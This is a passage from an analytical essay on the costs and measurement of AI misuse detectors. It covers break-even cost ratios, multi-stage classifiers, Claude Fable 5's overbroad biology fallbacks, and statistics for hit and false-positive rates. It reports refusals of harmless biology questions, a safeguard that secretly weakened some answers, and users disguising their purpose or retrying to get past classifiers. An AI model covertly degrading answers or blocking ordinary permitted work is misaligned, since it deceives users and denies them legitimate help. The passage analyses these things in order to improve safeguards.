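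| 10,000 | 1 in 950,000 | 1 in 19 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |

A system that flags 0.05% of traffic and catches only 10% of misuse can be worth using at lower base rates than the invented detector, which catches 95%. This fits Axelsson's argument, but it holds only when each is compared with no detector. A company that considers a miss extremely bad would still prefer the detector that catches more.

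A detector is also the wrong choice when misuse is so common that flagging everything costs less, which happens when π exceeds (1 − F)/(1 − F + r(1 − H)). For the invented detector at a cost ratio of 1,000, this limit is about 1.9%.

The table assumes that the detector costs nothing to run, which matters more at very low flag rates. If screening one exchange costs as much as k false alarms, the condition becomes π > (F + k)/(F + rH). If screening 1,000 exchanges costs as much as one false alarm, the required base rate rises by a tenth for the invented detector but triples for a system with a false positive rate of 0.05%. Anthropic's newest system costs less to compute than its older ones, and that saving may therefore lower the break-even base rate more than a further reduction in false alarms would.

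A company can use these limits without knowing π exactly. Suppose it believes that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500,000 of its exchanges are harmful, and that its system flags 0.05% of all exchanges with a hit rate of 50%. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the system is worth using across that whole range, as long as running it costs very little. At a cost ratio of 10, it is worth using only if the rate of misuse is close to 1 in 10,000, so the company would need a much better estimate of π.

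## How do the costs of false alarms and misses depend on what a flag triggers?

The cost ratio compares the harm from a miss with the harm from a false alarm, and the harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. If a flag only sends the exchange to a second classifier, the user never notices a mistake. If it leads to a police report, an innocent person may need a lawyer. A company therefore has a different cost ratio for each action a flag might trigger, and the same detector can be good enough for some actions and far too imprecise for others.

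The averted fraction a, the share of the harm in a caught case that the action prevents, varies too. Leaving running costs aside, acting on flags is cheaper than never flagging when

**precision > 1/(1 + ar)**

### From logging to a police report

The table applies this condition to seven actions, using invented costs. Wrongly refusing one legitimate request costs 1 unit, and missing a harmful exchange costs 1,000.

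| Action | Who bears most of a false alarm | Cost of a false alarm | Harm averted | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the exchange | The user, whose data stays on file | 0.001 | 5% | 0.002% |
| Run a second classifier | The company, in computing | 0.005 | 50% | 0.001% |
| Human review | The company, in wages, and the user, in privacy | 2 | 70% | 0.28% |
| Answer from a weaker model | The user | 0.2 | 40% | 0.05% |
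| Refusal | The user | 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Suspend the account | The user, who loses all access | 200 | 80% | 20% |
| Report to the authorities | The user, and the investigators | 4,000 | 90% | 82% |

The invented detector has a precision of 0.94%, which is enough to justify the first five actions. Suspending accounts would require a precision about 21 times as high.

Logging needs so little precision that the company could log everything. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a randomly chosen exchange has a 0.01% chance of being harmful, which is five times the precision the table requires for logging. In its launch post for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic says it will keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to help it recognise attacks spread over many requests and find false positives. Logging is a drawback for users with confidential data, though. The ARC Prize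 Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of its private questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

The table compares each action with doing nothing. A company that already refuses flagged requests should compare suspension with refusal, and suspension then requires higher precision. Suspension averts 300 more units of harm than refusal if the user is guilty and causes 199 more if the user is innocent, so it is better only when the probability of guilt is above 199/499, or 40%. The company would have to be 97% sure of guilt to prefer a police report to a suspension.

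Most of these costs fall on people outside the company. The company pays for computing and reviewers, but wrongful refusals hurt users and misses hurt the public. A company that counted only its own expenses would refuse too often, because refusals would seem to cost it almost nothing, and it would use human reviewers too little.

Severe actions usually follow further investigation. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic describes investigators reviewing suspicious activity before the company bans the accounts involved. It also shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", according to its September report on misuse (Anthropic, 2026). For a ban, the relevant precision is therefore that of the whole investigation, which can be far higher than that of the classifier that started it.

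### A break-even condition for each stage

Suppose the invented detector passes its 10,094 flagged exchanges, 95 of them harmful, to a stronger classifier instead of blocking them. The second classifier flags 80% of the harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones, which gives 76 hits and about 100 false alarms. The company refuses only those requests. Each check by the second classifier costs 0.01 units, where one unit is again the cost of a wrongful refusal, so the checks cost about 101 units in all. For simplicity, the example assumes that a refusal prevents all the harm and that the first stage costs nothing to run.

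Let p be the precision of the first stage, H₂ and F₂ the second stage's hit rate and false positive rate on the exchanges it receives, and s the cost of a check. The company then has separate questions to answer:

- Refusing what the second stage flags is worthwhile if pH₂r > (1 − p)F₂. Here r must be above 1.3.
- Sending exchanges to the second stage is worthwhile if pH₂r > (1 − p)F₂ + s. Here r must be above 2.6.
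- The second stage is better than refusing everything the first stage flags if (1 − p)(1 − F₂) > p(1 − H₂)r + s. Here r must be below 516.

These are the gains over never flagging, in wrongful refusals per million exchanges:

| Cost ratio | Refuse on first-stage flags | Refuse only if both stages flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9,809 | −49 |
| 10 | −9,049 | 559 |
| 100 | −499 | 7,399 |
| 1,000 | 85,001 | 75,799 |

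At a cost ratio of 2, the second stage's flags are precise enough to act on, because their 43% precision exceeds the 33% threshold probability. But finding them costs more than they are worth, so a company that looked only at the final flags would wrongly conclude that the system had a net benefit.

At a cost ratio of 1,000, the second stage does more harm than good. It spares about 9,900 legitimate requests but lets through 19 harmful ones the first stage caught. A company this worried about misses should lower the second stage's threshold or refuse on the first flag. The second stage also can't recover the five harmful exchanges the first stage missed, so the overall hit rate is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%.

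A developer has to measure H₂ and F₂ on exchanges that the first stage has flagged. Harmless exchanges in that group tend to look suspicious, so the second classifier's false positive rate on ordinary traffic would probably underestimate F₂. Claude Opus 5 has a two-stage system of this kind, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

### When the second stage is a person

Human reviewers have limited time. If a team can read only 2,000 of the invented detector's 10,094 flags and picks them at random, it will see about 19 of the 95 harmful exchanges. The hit rate of the whole system is then 19%, even if the reviewers never make a mistake.

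With the stricter setting described earlier, which catches 70 harmful exchanges and raises 500 false alarms, the team could read every flag. The software's hit rate would fall from 95% to 70%, but the combined hit rate of the software and the team would rise to 70%. A benchmark that tested the software alone would rank the looser setting higher, although the stricter one works better for this team.

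Reviewers may also become less attentive when nearly every flag is wrong. If they recognise a share h of the harmful exchanges they read, the system's hit rate falls from H to hH. This raises the lower limit on the cost ratio, as a smaller averted fraction does. The cost ratio here is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of one needless review.

The evidence that h falls is indirect, because it comes from studies of industrial and ship operators that Axelsson cited. If reviewers of AI traffic also lost trust once half the warnings were false, even the stricter setting would fail, because only 12% of its flags are correct. Putting a second classifier in front of the reviewers would help a lot, raising precision from 0.94% to 43%.

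The comparison between a ship's crew and reviewers may not hold, because an alarm interrupts the crew in the middle of other work, while reading flags may be a reviewer's whole job. A company can test whether it holds by slipping known harmful exchanges into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Anthropic's plans for business customers would move this work to people who may well have other duties. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system in which customers keep the data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. If Anthropic sets the threshold and the customer reads the flags, Anthropic determines the number of false alarms but no longer has to review most of them.

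### Claude Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic called this a "fallback", and the app told users when it happened.

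Anthropic came close to always flagging biology requests. The launch post said that "most" biology and chemistry requests would fall back, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) said that Anthropic had intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". Yet fewer than 5% of all sessions had any fallback, because that figure averages over all traffic and so didn't show the almost complete block on biology.

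Anthropic gave several reasons. It did not want to delay everyone's access by weeks or months to wait for a better classifier. Its tests indicated that Fable could give a malicious user help with biological weapons that was not available elsewhere. It also found harmful and legitimate research hard to tell apart. For example, researchers grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. People with bad intentions can therefore present dangerous work as ordinary research.

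Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain this was enough. Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy and potentially for designing dangerous viruses.

Anthropic expected complaints. Dianne Penn of the company told Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) that the model might initially block some benign requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash over rerouted questions.

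Much of the early anger concerned another safeguard, which Fortune (2026) reported made Fable secretly weaken its answers to some questions about building advanced AI. A user who receives a secretly weakened answer doesn't know to rephrase the question or go elsewhere, so a false alarm does more harm than it would with an open fallback. Anthropic later changed this safeguard to trigger a fallback too, according to the change log in its system card, which describes the model's safety tests.

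An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives some idea of the false positive rate at launch. It put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8:

| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
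| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics, computer security | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

On the first four subjects, the false positive rate was 43/60, or 72%. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The false positive rate was higher for high-school biology than for virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, that difference could be chance.

Fallbacks from Fable to Opus made it hard for independent evaluators to decide what they were measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index and included Opus's answers in Fable's score. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable's safeguards intervened on about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the change of model in a separate log, which evaluators had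 to search to find out which model had done the work.

Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable in two ways on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which shows how much the action after a flag matters. A false alarm on an exam question does little harm if another good model answers it. But flagging a question may also prevent equally little harm if Opus 4.8, the weaker model, answers it well.

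Developers who used Fable through Anthropic's API got refusals by default and had to set up fallbacks themselves. A false alarm from the same classifier was therefore worse for them than for users of the app.

Anthropic suspended access to both models after the launch. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported their return on 3 July. On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's written rules, with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained it. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology would now usually reach Fable, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design would go to the newer Opus 5.

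### What the 85% leaves out

Fallbacks could have dropped partly because the new classifier misses more misuse. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content and dual-use research (research with both beneficial and harmful applications), but its post gives no hit rate before or after the change.

To see why this matters, suppose that users ask 1,000,000 biology questions, of which 100 are harmful, and that the launch classifier flagged 950,000 of them, including all the harmful ones. A classifier with 85% fewer flags would flag 142,500. Whether it is an improvement depends on how many harmful questions are among the 807,500 that it no longer flags:

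| Harmful questions the new classifier misses | Its hit rate | The old classifier is better if a miss is as bad as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | (never better) |
| 1 | 99% | more than about 807,000 false alarms |
| 10 | 90% | more than about 81,000 false alarms |
| 50 | 50% | more than about 16,000 false alarms |

Each of the four rows is consistent with an 85% fall. A company with a cost ratio of 10,000 would be better off with the new classifier in every row. At a ratio of a million, it would be worse off if the new classifier missed even one more harmful question than the old one.

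Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it reported a fall in "biology-related fallbacks", which is a change in the flag rate. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the classifiers fired 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions", which is a change in the false positive rate on the easiest harmless cases. The two changes could be similar if nearly all fallbacks came from elementary questions. A researcher with a legitimate virology question might have noticed no improvement.

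Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) dates Fable 5.1 to 1 September. Fable 5.1 kept the narrower biology classifier, and research questions still go to an Opus model. Anthropic is instead opening Mythos 5.1 to vetted life scientists. Separating these users makes sense under the cost model. Blocking is harder to justify for them because misuse is presumably rarer among them, and because a false alarm that stops a professional's work does more harm than one that interrupts a student.

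*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says Anthropic has since put similar biology classifiers on Opus 5.5, which falls back to Opus 5. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, so a user whose harmless question is blocked at that stage now pays for the mistake. Anthropic's help page for Fable, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks and that false positive rates are lowest in the categories where the charge applies, but it doesn't publish the rates.

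### Does a catastrophic miss justify any number of false alarms?

Anthropic defended the broad launch classifier by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In a post on biological risk, it argues that high consequences and increasing plausibility together make the problem a priority. Put in terms of expected cost, the argument assumes that an attack would do enormous harm, that a false alarm does little, and that blocking a harmful exchange meaningfully reduces the chance of an attack. It also assumes that the company should minimise expected cost. If these assumptions hold, the cost ratio is very high, and even very low precision is enough to justify blocking.

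Suppose that an attack would be as bad as 10 billion false alarms. The effective cost ratio, ar, is then 10 billion times the chance of an attack that blocking one harmful exchange removes:

| Chance removed per harmful exchange blocked | Effective cost ratio | Cheapest policy with the invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 10 | Never flag |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | Detector |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | Always flag |

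One objection is that anyone who says no number of false alarms is too many should block all of biology, or not release the model at all, because always flagging has a lower cost than the invented detector above an effective cost ratio of 198,000. Anthropic could reply that it nearly did block all of biology. Blocking only one subject kept the false alarms away from most users, and Anthropic narrowed the block about two months later, once it had a better classifier. This is a good defence of a temporary block but a weaker one of a permanent block, since the cost of false alarms keeps growing.

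A permanent block also makes it harder to assume that false alarms do little harm. Anthropic says that AI has the greatest potential to do good in biology and medicine. A decision to block an answer because it has a small chance of contributing to an attack must also take into account its small chance of contributing to a cure. The average false alarm may therefore do much more harm than a few minutes of annoyance, especially to researchers.

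Another objection is that blocked users can go elsewhere. Fable's fallback immediately gives them an answer from another capable model, so the block averts only the harm that Fable would have added. Anthropic's September report covers misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and all but one of the cases involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counts five cases of research that could have aided biological weapons. McPhillips reports for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that the people involved had disguised the purpose of their work to get past the safeguards. If a flag averts only 1% of the harm, the invented detector is worth using only if a miss is at least 10,500 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 105.

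Anthropic answers that Fable could provide capabilities that such people "could not find anywhere else". The case count doesn't refute this, because Fable was on the market for less than three of those months and almost all of its biology answers were blocked for most of that time. The absence of Fable cases could mean that attackers didn't need it, or that the classifiers worked. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* also says that the findings about these cases met some scepticism. Even if Anthropic is right today, the averted fraction will shrink if competitors release equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

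Nobody can measure the probabilities in the table, although they determine which policy is best. When Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for an earlier model, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that if the company couldn't rule out the risk, it wanted to "bias towards caution", and it could relax the rules if further tests showed they were unnecessary. That is reasonable when the precaution is reversible and the harm is not. But being unable to rule out a risk is not an estimate of its probability, and a company could say the same about almost any capable model.

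It can help to evaluate the whole policy instead of a single exchange. If an attack is as bad as 10 billion false alarms, blocking a million harmless biology questions is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 1 in 10,000. People will still disagree, but they can see that they disagree about how much the blocking lowers that chance.

### Misuse that a detector deters

So far, we have assumed that the base rate is the same under every policy. This may make never flagging look too good, because people might attempt more misuse if they knew that nobody was watching. A company that switched off its detector would then face a higher base rate than the one it measured while the detector was running.

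Let π₁ be the base rate with the detector and π₀ the base rate without it, and assume that the total traffic stays the same. Never flagging costs π₀r per case, so the detector is cheaper when

π₁(1 − H)r + (1 − π₁)F < π₀r

If misuse without the detector would be g times as common, then π₀ = gπ₁, and solving for r gives

**r > ((1 − π₁)/π₁) × F/(g − 1 + H)**

With g = 1, this is the earlier break-even condition. For a false positive rate of 1% and a base rate of 1 in 10,000 while the detector is running, the lower limit is:

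| Misuse without the detector, compared with now | Detector with H = 95% | Detector with H = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 105 | never worthwhile |
| Twice as common | 51 | 100 |
| 10 times as common | 10 | 11 |
| 100 times as common | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Deterrence can therefore justify using a detector that fails the ordinary test. The upper limit hardly changes, because flagging everything catches all misuse, however much there is.

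The last column shows a weakness in the objection. A detector that catches nothing gets almost as much credit for strong deterrence as one that catches 95%, because people are deterred by the belief that they will be caught. A false claim to be monitoring traffic would have the same effect until people found out. To credit its detector with deterrence, a company needs evidence that attackers respond to the detector's actual performance.

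Attackers may also just move to another model. The company's own base rate would fall, but the harm would happen elsewhere. Let d be the share of the missing misuse that people really give up. The condition then becomes

**r > (1 − π₁)F / (π₁H + d(π₀ − π₁))**

If misuse would be 10 times as common without the detector, but only a tenth of the deterred misuse is abandoned rather than moved elsewhere, the lower limit is 54 instead of 10. If all of it moves elsewhere, the limit is 105 again. A company can ignore d if it cares only about misuse of its own products, but not if it claims to protect the public.

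A detector can increase the number of attempts, because people whose requests fail try again. If the hit rate is 95% and the outcomes are independent, someone who makes ten attempts has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic says it probably can't prevent every general method of bypassing its classifiers, but wants to make such methods slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Charging for blocked requests serves the same purpose.

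Never flagging is still a fair baseline if the company uses the base rate it would have without a detector. That rate is hard to estimate because a company that has always run a detector has never observed it. Testing a classifier silently on live traffic doesn't reveal it either, since users who already expect monitoring may behave as if the classifier could block them.

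## How can skill be measured when almost every case is harmless?

The break-even conditions treat the hit rate H, the false positive rate F and the base rate π as known, but a company has to estimate all three from samples. Harmful exchanges are so rare that a sample may contain too few to show how many the detector misses. Almost all exchanges are harmless, so even a tiny error rate on those can dominate the results.

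### How many test cases are enough?

A detector that raises no false alarms on n harmless exchanges may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − F)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when F is about 3/n. With 95% confidence, F is therefore below 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To show that F is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 harmless exchanges without a false alarm. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the company needs about 46,000 exchanges.

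*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, and warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. Small tests of detectors have the same problem. Zero false alarms in 1,000 exchanges show only that the false alarm rate F is below 0.3%, whereas three in 10,000 show that it is below about 0.08%.

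Suppose that the company tests the invented detector on 50 harmful exchanges and 10,000 harmless ones, at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The detector catches 47 of the 50 and raises 100 false alarms:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 94% | 84% to 98% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 0.82% to 1.2% |
| Lowest cost ratio at which it beats never flagging | 106 | 84 to 145 |
| Highest cost ratio at which it beats always flagging | 165,000 | 61,000 to 481,000 |

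The second-to-last row combines the worst ends of both intervals, and the last row combines the best ends. This is slightly too cautious, because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range for the lower limit narrows to about 86 to 131. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) handles a similar problem by drawing 200,000 plausible combinations of the unknown rates and looking at the spread of the results. This method also avoids treating a 100% hit rate on a small test as certain.

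The lower limit is fairly precise because it depends mainly on the false alarms, and harmless exchanges are easy to collect. The upper limit could be off by a factor of three in either direction because it depends on only three misses. Halving the width of the interval for H would take about 200 harmful exchanges, and the company would have to label about 2 million exchanges from random traffic to find that many. If the company writes the harmful exchanges itself, the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the difference between invented and real misuse.

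Published benchmarks can leave even the lower limit very uncertain. For example, the limit of 68 for Qwen3-30B-A3B on *PreAct-Bench* was based on one false alarm in about 200 plans. The 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0.09% to 2.8%, so the limit could be from about 12 to 375.

### Reviewers who mislabel one harmless case in a thousand

Most measurements rely on someone's judgement of which exchanges are harmful. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000,000 exchanges in the running example and recognise every harmful one, but mistakenly label 0.1% of the harmless ones harmful. They would produce about 1,000 false "harmful" labels along with the 100 true ones.

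The measured prevalence is then 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. The measured hit rate depends on which harmless exchanges the reviewers get wrong:

| | Truth | Reviewers' mistakes unrelated to the detector's | Reviewers mislabel only exchanges the detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges labelled harmful | 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Hit rate | 95% | 9.5% | 99.5% |
| Precision | 0.94% | 1.0% | 10.8% |
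| Lowest cost ratio at which the detector beats never flagging | 105 | 95 | 8 |

In the middle column, the detector seems to miss nine tenths of misuse because it correctly passes nearly all the harmless exchanges that reviewers mislabelled as misuse. In the last column, it seems almost perfect because reviewers make the same mistakes. Real results probably fall between the two, since an exchange that the detector flags may also look suspicious to a person.

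Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has had to deal with this problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. An AI model does most of the labelling. If it recognises a share h of violations and wrongly labels a share f of acceptable content, then

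measured prevalence = πh + (1 − π)f

When π is small, the relative error is roughly f/π − (1 − h). Missed violations can make the estimate too low by at most 100%, but false positives can make it too high by any amount. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about half of the positives from a labeller with an f of 0.1% are wrong. Dobi and colleagues therefore write the model's instructions to minimise false positives, as long as the model still recognises enough violations.

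A false positive rate of 0.1% would be very good for a human reviewer. When Dobi and colleagues replaced a single trained reviewer with a majority vote of three, the false positive rate fell by 1.9 percentage points on one policy and 1.3 on another, so a single reviewer's rate must have been at least that high. They don't describe how difficult the test items were, and reviewers would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary traffic.

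One remedy is to have a second reviewer check every "harmful" label. In the running example, this adds only 1,100 readings to the first million. If the second reviewer's mistakes were independent of the first's, about one false label would remain. But Pinterest's experts find that false labels usually fall on borderline content, where a second reviewer could easily make the same mistake.

### Finding what the detector missed

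Reviewing only the flagged exchanges takes much less work and measures precision, but it can't measure the hit rate, because 95 confirmed hits could be 95% of all misuse or 1% of it.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an extreme case from simulated conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations. Reviewing only flagged conversations would therefore have found no defects, but people who read all 100 confirmed 23 distinct ones. The system's AI judge often detected such problems, but the developers had never connected its scores to the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The simulations deliberately included many situations that the gate handled badly, so it might miss a smaller share of problems in ordinary use.

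The direct remedy is to audit a random sample of unflagged exchanges. The invented detector leaves 989,906 exchanges unflagged, of which 5 are harmful. An audit of 30,000 would probably find none of them. By the rule of three, the company could then conclude that at most 1 unflagged exchange in 10,000 is harmful, or up to 99 misses in total. With 95 confirmed hits, the hit rate would be at least 95/194, or 49%. To show that it is at least 90%, the company would have to read about 280,000 unflagged exchanges.

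The audit is more useful for comparing the detector with always flagging. That comparison depends on the number of correct negatives per miss. If an audit of n unflagged exchanges finds no misuse, it shows that this number is at least about n/3. After reading 30,000 exchanges without finding misuse, the company knows that the detector beats always flagging at any cost ratio up to about 10,000.

A company can find more misses by sampling suspicious exchanges more heavily. It then weights each harmful exchange by one divided by its chance of selection, so an exchange with a 1 in 10 chance counts as 10. Pinterest selects content this way, using the number of views and a risk score. For the same number of labels, the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 on three policies. The weighted estimate remains unbiased even if the risk score is poor, as long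 as every item has some chance of selection.

Sampling too heavily from high-scoring items makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was under proportional sampling, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the result.

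Suppose the company spends its 30,000 readings on the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges and a random 20,000 of the rest. If four of the five misses have high scores, it finds all four, while a purely random audit would probably find none. But even if the random 20,000 contain no misses, there could still be about 147 among the 979,906 low-scoring exchanges, so the company can only claim a hit rate of at least 39%, down from 49%. The weighted audit is better than the random one for discovering how attackers evade the detector, but worse for ruling out a large number of low-scoring misses.

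### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

Epidemiologists often have to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The standard method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, starts from the earlier formula for the flag rate, rearranged as

q = F + π(H − F)

Solving for π gives

**π = (q − F) / (H − F)**

The denominator is the Peirce score, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls Youden's J, its name in medicine. The paper warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the score is small. Even a high score doesn't guarantee a stable estimate when harm is rare, because the numerator can also be tiny.

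The correction works well for common problems. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) uses it to estimate what share of add-on skills for AI agents have security vulnerabilities. A classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills. Its hit rate was 82.5% and its false positive rate was 5.8%, so the corrected estimate is (0.261 − 0.058) / (0.825 − 0.058), or 26.5%.

The invented detector flags 1.0094% of exchanges, so the correction gives (0.010094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or exactly 1 in 10,000. But the accuracy of this estimate depends on knowing F almost perfectly. If the company believed F was 0.9%, it would estimate 1,163 harmful exchanges per million instead of 100, and if it believed F was 1.1%, it would estimate −965 per million.

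Negative estimates are a known problem. The classifier in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a false positive rate of 3.2%, and the study set its estimate to zero whenever the classifier flagged a smaller share than that. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a system flags nothing, as their gate did, the corrected estimate is zero or less, no matter how many defects there are.

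In the test on 10,000 harmless exchanges, the standard error of F is about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the base rate π that the company wants to estimate. The company would need about 4.5 million harmless exchanges to reduce the standard error of π to half of π. If it could label that much random traffic, it could count the harmful exchanges directly. Even if the company knew F exactly, a million exchanges would be too few to estimate π well, because the number of false alarms varies by about 100 from one million exchanges to the next, and that variation is as large as the number of harmful exchanges.

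The correction is useless if a company estimates F by running the detector on random traffic and treating every exchange as harmless. This estimate is quite accurate when harm is rare, but it makes F equal to q in the formula, so the estimated prevalence is zero.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which counts pregnancies mentioned in police reports of car crashes, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless at a prevalence near 1 in 1,000. The study applies the correction only to a subset of reports where the apparent prevalence is about a thousand times higher. A company could do the same with a second classifier. The one in the earlier two-stage example, with a hit rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, flags 176 of the 10,094 exchanges it receives:

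| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated harmful exchanges in all traffic, from the first stage | Estimated harmful exchanges among the flagged ones, from the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1,163 | 108 |
| 1.0% (correct) | 100 | 95 |
| 1.1% | −965 | 82 |

The second estimate is usable because harm is about 94 times as common among flagged exchanges as in all traffic. But it doesn't include the exchanges the first stage missed, so the company still needs the random audit.

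### Data sets built from a detector's own flags

Researchers who can't label a million cases sometimes run a detector and treat whatever it flags as the events they want to study. The resulting data set contains false alarms that nobody can recognise without an independent source. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used a detector that looked for US economic announcements by searching for sudden moves in stock-index futures. They compared its results with an independent source, the official announcement dates.

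They ran the detector on three groups of candidate dates:

| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Dates flagged | Share of flags that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 | 0.0% |
| First Friday of each month, for employment figures | 82% | 122 | 9.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16, for inflation figures | 10.5% | 596 | 81.7% |

Averaging the precision on the first two groups would predict 95.5% on the third. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%, and the actual precision was 18.3%. The detector had a programming error that made it flag about 36% of ordinary dates. The error could not show up in the Federal Reserve meetings, because all of them had an announcement and so none could be flagged wrongly.

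These figures come from a single market and one simple type of detector, so AI companies should not expect the same error rates. But the arithmetic is the same if a company builds a collection of "known misuse" from its classifier's flags. With the invented detector, 99% of the collection would be harmless. The company would also measure a hit rate of 100% on it, because it would contain only exchanges the classifier had flagged.

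Huang and colleagues also show that such contamination doesn't always make a result conservative. On the same data, the false events made the average market reaction look smaller by one measure and larger by another.

### Detecting a change in accuracy

Even careful estimates of H and F can become outdated when users or attackers change their behaviour. Watching the flag rate won't reveal new attacks that get past the detector, because they add no flags. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tried to detect such changes without labelling any new traffic. It trained a small probe on a safety classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that each of the classifier's verdicts is wrong. An alarm goes off when likely errors become more common than they were in earlier traffic.

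They tested the alarm on Llama-Guard-3, an openly available safety classifier. They mixed ordinary recorded traffic with a category of harm that the probe had not seen in training, and raised that category's share from zero to 30% over 19,000 exchanges. They did this ten times for each of ten categories. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at which point the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no new category, a false alarm rate of 15.6%.

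A monitor that always raised an alarm would also have caught all ten categories, so the probe's skill depends on those 14 false alarms, which give it a Peirce score of 0.84. A simpler monitor, which only compares the classifier's current scores with earlier ones, caught all 100 changes with no false alarms, for a score of 1. But the probe detected the changes earlier, at 11.5% of traffic instead of 13.4%, and the company can retrain it to correct some of the classifier's errors.

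Neither monitor has shown that it can detect a change in very rare misuse. The median alarm came after about 420 exchanges from the new category. If misuse rose from 1 in 10,000 exchanges to 1 in 1,000, a company would have a serious problem, but the new rate would still be more than 100 times lower than the rate at the median alarm. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories one after another, some of the later ones never triggered an alarm. Their drift was simulated, and the alarm may work differently on real changes. A company with rare misuse would therefore need regular random audits as well.

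### Precision over a range of base rates

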